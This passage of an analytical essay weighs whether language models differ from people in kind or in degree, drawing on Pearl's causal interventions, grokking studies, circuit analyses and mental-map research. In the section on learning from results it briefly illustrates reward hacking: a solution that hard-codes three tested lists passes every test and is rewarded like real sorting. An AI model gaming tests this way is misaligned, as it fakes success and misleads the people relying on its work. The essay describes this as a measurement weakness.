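Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment supports a difference of kind, because they hold that no amount of text supplies the link between words and things. The coherence tests by Vafa and colleagues give scores between 0 and 1, which suits a difference of degree. Shanahan uses both ideas. He denies that a bare language model has beliefs, but thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add images, tools and a body.

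A critic who says that a chatbot has never touched a coconut doesn't contradict an enthusiast who says that chatbots make fewer mistakes every year. Neither says whether a model's way of working changes at some point.

### Watching and acting

The most familiar candidate for what language models lack is contact with the world. The best reply is that contact is a matter of degree, and language can make up for some of what is missing. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who were blind from birth to compare animals by appearance. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but agreed much less about colour. They seem to have inferred many features from the type of animal and where it lives. Blind people have other senses, so the study doesn't show what someone could learn from language alone, but it does show that people can know a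 lot about things they can't perceive directly.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a more precise candidate for a difference in kind, the difference between observing something and making it happen. Suppose a village bell rings on half of all days, and the bakery opens on exactly those days. The baker might open because he hears the bell, or he and the bell-ringer might follow the same market calendar. In either case, the probability that the bakery is open, given that the bell has rung, is 1.

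Suppose a visitor rings the bell on a day chosen at random. Pearl writes the probability that the bakery opens as P(open | do(ring)), where "do" means that someone has set the bell ringing regardless of its usual causes. This probability is 1 if the baker listens for the bell and 0.5 if he follows the calendar. Someone who only recorded when the bell rang and when the bakery opened could never tell the two versions apart. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that observations alone leave the effects of some interventions undetermined in almost every causal system.

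More text won't remove this limit if training on text is just observation on a huge scale, but text also describes interventions. A village newsletter might report that a boy rang the bell as a joke and the bakery stayed shut. The reader observes only words, but the words describe what happened when the boy intervened. Laboratory reports, repair manuals and complaints about recipes describe many more interventions. Pearl made a similar point in a 2023 interview, noting that people who already have causal models write the text that language models learn from.

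This narrows the gap, but critics doubt that it closes it. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text but cannot work out new ones. A model could correctly say that the baker ignores the bell in this village but have no way to work out whether the same is true in the next village.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in the same year that a system can learn such a method by watching. They trained artificial agents to imitate experts who first experimented and then used what they had found. The agents could later discover causal links that never appeared in their training data, as long as they could run their own experiments. Passive training can therefore teach a system how to experiment, but the system still has to run a new experiment itself to learn from it. A pure text predictor can't run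 experiments, and it depends on people to choose which ones to run and report.

### Learning from results

Concern for truth is another candidate for a difference in kind. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, better predictions would never amount to trying to get things right. The best reply is that we usually judge whether people care about the truth by what they do, such as checking a claim or correcting a mistake, and a system can do these things to varying degrees. That doesn't settle whether the system cares in Haugeland's sense, but it does separate caring from its effects on behavior.

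Post-training on results affects both candidates. A developer gives the model a programming problem, has it write many solutions and runs each one against a set of tests. The training program then changes the weights to make the successful solutions more likely. The model's own output now helps determine what happens next, so the model is no longer just predicting what somebody else wrote. In Pearl's terms, it receives evidence about what happens when it does something.

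Researchers disagree about how much training on results adds. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. The trained models succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This suggests a difference of degree, in which training makes a model more likely to use methods it already had. Mingjie Liu and colleagues soon reported that much longer training let a model solve problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both studies used models that are small or old by current standards.

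The tests can also be a poor proxy for the truth. Suppose a program must sort any list, but the developer tests it on only three. A solution that stores those three sorted lists passes every test, so training will reward it as much as a real sorting method. Results are also much easier to check in programming and mathematics than in history or marriage advice.

Tools let a model correct its mistakes while it is in use. A model that runs its own program and reads an error message has learned something from acting, even if it learned everything else from text. Its weights normally stay the same, so the lesson lasts only as long as the message remains in its input or in saved notes, whereas a person who burns a hand on a stove remembers the lesson without notes.

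Reward-based training and tools therefore give a system some contact with the world and some ability to intervene in it, which pure text prediction does not provide. The difference lies in how much of the world can correct these systems and how long the correction lasts. Whether they care about the truth remains open, because a system could respond to every correction without caring about any of them.

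### When a network changes its method

Using many heuristics looks different in kind from using one general method, since a heuristic that works on familiar cases may fail completely on new ones. Researchers have watched a small network go from memorising answers to using a general method, a phenomenon called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happened.

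The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 makes 7. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

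The network had learned to add by rotation. It assigns each number a the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum, and sums that differ by 113 have the same angle because they are whole turns apart. For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and lower if it isn't.

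With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, so the network could easily output it instead of the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we count the circles equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues worked out this procedure from the network's weights and activations, then checked it by removing frequencies (the values of k). Without the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

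They also used these frequencies to track the general method during training, and found that it had developed steadily before the accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then gradually removed the memorised answers, and the jump came during this last stage. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers had badly hampered the general method until then.

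A stored list of answers and a procedure for addition are different kinds of mechanism, but the network moved gradually from one to the other and contained both for a while. A sudden change in what a system can do is therefore poor evidence of an equally sudden change inside it. Anyone who tested the network only on its training examples would also have missed the internal change, because it scored 100 per cent on them both before and after.

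Even the general method is made of crude parts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with 512 hidden units that added numbers on a clock with 23 hours. Each unit settled on a single frequency and gave a signal too noisy to be reliable by itself. Together the units worked like a majority vote, in which the noise cancelled out and the correct sum won. Someone who examined only one unit might call it a heuristic, even though it is part of a general method. The difference between a heuristic and a general method therefore depends partly on how the parts combine.

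Thresholds aren't always this clear. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings could produce different mechanisms for the same task.

Language models learn under different conditions from the network trained on modular addition, which had one exact rule to learn and saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Most text follows no single rule, and a language model may see a passage only once. Studies of how language models do ordinary addition have reached different conclusions. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B combined many simple heuristics, such as units that respond when one of the numbers falls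 within a certain range. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that three language models, including a version of Llama 3, added by rotation. A model may do both, or the two groups may have described the same process at different levels.

### Whether fluency has its own machinery

If fluency and knowledge of the world differ in kind, a network might use separate mechanisms for them, as the human brain seems to. Hanna and colleagues looked for this separation in five base models with two to eight billion weights. They chose five tasks that require formal competence, such as preferring "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and five that require functional competence, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple.

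For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for most of the model's performance. They tested the circuit for "The keys on the cabinet" by replacing activations outside it with those from a prompt such as "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is" instead of "are". The circuit passed if the model kept at least 85 per cent of its normal performance. On average, the circuit for this task contained 0.7 per cent of a model's connections.

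The circuits for different tasks had little in common. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 20 of the 180 distinct connections between them. Pairs of formal tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, only slightly higher than the 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one. The models therefore don't seem to have a single region for language like the one that Fedorenko and colleagues describe in the brain.

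The researchers did find a divide with a different measure. They ran each circuit on the other tasks and scored its performance. A score of 0 meant it did no better than the model does on the misleading prompt, and 1 meant it matched the full model's normal performance. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task performed another, and 0.14 when both tasks were functional. When the tasks were of different types, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. These differences are small, but a program that grouped tasks by their scores put all the formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional ones. The divide was clearer when the researchers defined circuits by whole components or individual units instead of connections.

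The three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation (which box holds an object, what colour it is and who is giving it to whom) had a relatively high average overlap of 0.27. The models may use some of the same mechanisms for all three, although this was much less clear on the other measure.

These results fit a network with many specialised circuits, in which the grammar circuits have somewhat more in common with one another than with the rest. They don't support a sharp division between fluency and knowledge inside a language model. The models were small and had no post-training, and every task required a one-token answer, so the results provide little evidence about longer reasoning.

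### How complete people's own models are

The case for a difference of degree is stronger if people's models of the world are also incomplete and inconsistent. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002 by asking people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first rated their understanding of 48 items from 1 to 7, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. After trying to explain them, they rated their understanding lower.

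Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or how to cook something. Part of the effect may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works often wants to know how to connect a phone to it. People may therefore rate how well they can use an object until they have to describe its parts.

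*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. Few people would have a world model if having one required a complete and consistent account of how things work.

People's mental maps have similar faults. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people to judge the direction from one place to another. According to Tversky's *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992), most people thought Reno, Nevada, was east of San Diego, California, though it is to the west. People seem to remember that Nevada is east of California and infer the directions between cities from their states. Most of them also put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, though it is further south.

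Barenholtz found a similar coarse sorting when he probed Llama-2-7B, which mostly put places in the right country but was much less accurate within countries. The similarity is suggestive, but Barenholtz measured what a probe could extract from the network, while Stevens and Coupe measured people's answers. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask a language model which direction one city lies from another, leaving out San Diego and Reno because the model has probably read about that example. Invented maps would make a better test, and Stevens and Coupe found the effect with those too.

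People's mental maps can even be incoherent in the sense that Vafa and colleagues tested. In one study Tversky describes, students judged an ordinary campus building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map could show both distances. Tversky concludes that people don't seem to have a single coherent map of a place, because their errors are systematic rather than the random errors we would expect from a good map that had faded.

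Vafa and colleagues reasoned similarly when they compared the directions from the network trained on random taxi routes with a correct map plus random errors. If systematic errors prove that a network has no map, they should prove the same about people, who can usually navigate familiar places. It seems better to conclude that both can have partial models that fail in particular ways. Scores on the coherence tests vary widely even between networks of the same design, which also fits a difference of degree.

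People can repair an incomplete model once they notice a problem, an advantage that this comparison could hide. Tversky expects that someone asked for both distances together would make them equal, because people know that distance is the same in both directions. Similarly, someone who can't explain how a zip works can take one apart. Researchers could test whether language models also make such repairs by pointing out a contradiction and seeing whether the correction carries over to related questions.

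van Dijk and colleagues draw a similar lesson about tests of thought, which they describe as a continuum. A person can be excellent at logic but terrible at composing music, and we don't conclude from ordinary mistakes that people can't think. They recommend measuring more than success and failure, since a model that has 51 per cent confidence in a wrong answer is less badly wrong than one that is certain. This is good advice for measuring differences of degree, but a finer scale can't show whether some property is missing.

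### Language models as a special case

LeCun contrasts "word models", which predict tokens, with world models, and argues that general intelligence will require a different design. In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) tries to put both on one scale, replying that language models already are world models, though of a very restricted kind.

Dubois treats the text so far as the state and the choice of a token as an action. The next state is the text with that token added.

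The construction is valid but proves very little. The rule for adding tokens would be the same for a system that chose them at random, and Dubois acknowledges that a language model contributes only its choice of token. The states are also texts, so two lists of moves that lead to the same Othello board count as different states. The definition therefore can't settle the question at issue, which is whether the model treats them alike. Dubois also relies on the experiments with Othello-GPT and Llama-2, which are much better evidence than the definition.

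The proposal includes a series of steps from language models to LeCun's alternative. In the first step, a model could predict several tokens at once. In the second, it could predict a summary of the text to come, and in the third, its own next internal state. Ordinary text is enough to train all three. The last step is LeCun's design, JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what an agent will observe after it takes an action. Training it requires records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates that there are about a billion such records, compared with ten trillion tokens of text.

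Dubois describes the whole path as continuous, yet writes that "the true break comes at the JEPA step". He means a practical break, because suitable data become scarce there and nobody knows the best architecture. But Pearl's distinction falls at the same step, where a system has to learn the effects of actions instead of just predicting what comes next. Dubois's proposal therefore makes several differences look like matters of degree but doesn't remove the one that Pearl identified.

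Dubois also says little about how current models learn from acting. When a language model runs a program and reads the result, it produces the sort of record that JEPA needs, though only for events inside a computer. Learning this way doesn't require a new architecture, but it may not lead to a good model of pouring water or walking on ice, because learning those requires sensors and a body, or a very good simulator.

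### Judging by usefulness

van Dijk and colleagues take another approach and ask when it is useful to describe a language model as understanding something. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to others because this helps us predict what they will do. If someone is running towards a bus stop, we assume that they want to catch the bus and expect them to wave at the driver. We don't need to know anything about their brain.

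The same approach could justify saying that a chatbot "knows" how to write a formal letter or "thinks" that a user meant a different city. It wouldn't help engineers land a rover on Mars, where a physical model predicts much more. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether a chatbot really understands that we have to discover before choosing our words.

Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may need a stricter standard. A scientific explanation should also fit with other theories and cover many cases, and talk of a chatbot's beliefs might do neither. A shopkeeper and a neuroscientist could therefore reasonably describe the same chatbot differently.

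This approach helps with words such as "understands", but it is less suited to the question of world models. Van Dijk and colleagues emphasise that we can never observe another agent's mental states from outside, but researchers can look for a representation of the board inside a network, change it and see whether the next move changes. Whether that representation exists doesn't depend on whether it is useful to say so.

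Van Dijk and colleagues' pragmatic standard can also count against attributing knowledge to a model. People who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly, and used that to judge its arithmetic, made worse predictions because they assumed that its abilities were related in the way a person's are. Anyone applying the standard would have to stop saying that the model understands economics, or say so only about questions where attributing understanding to it predicts what it will do.
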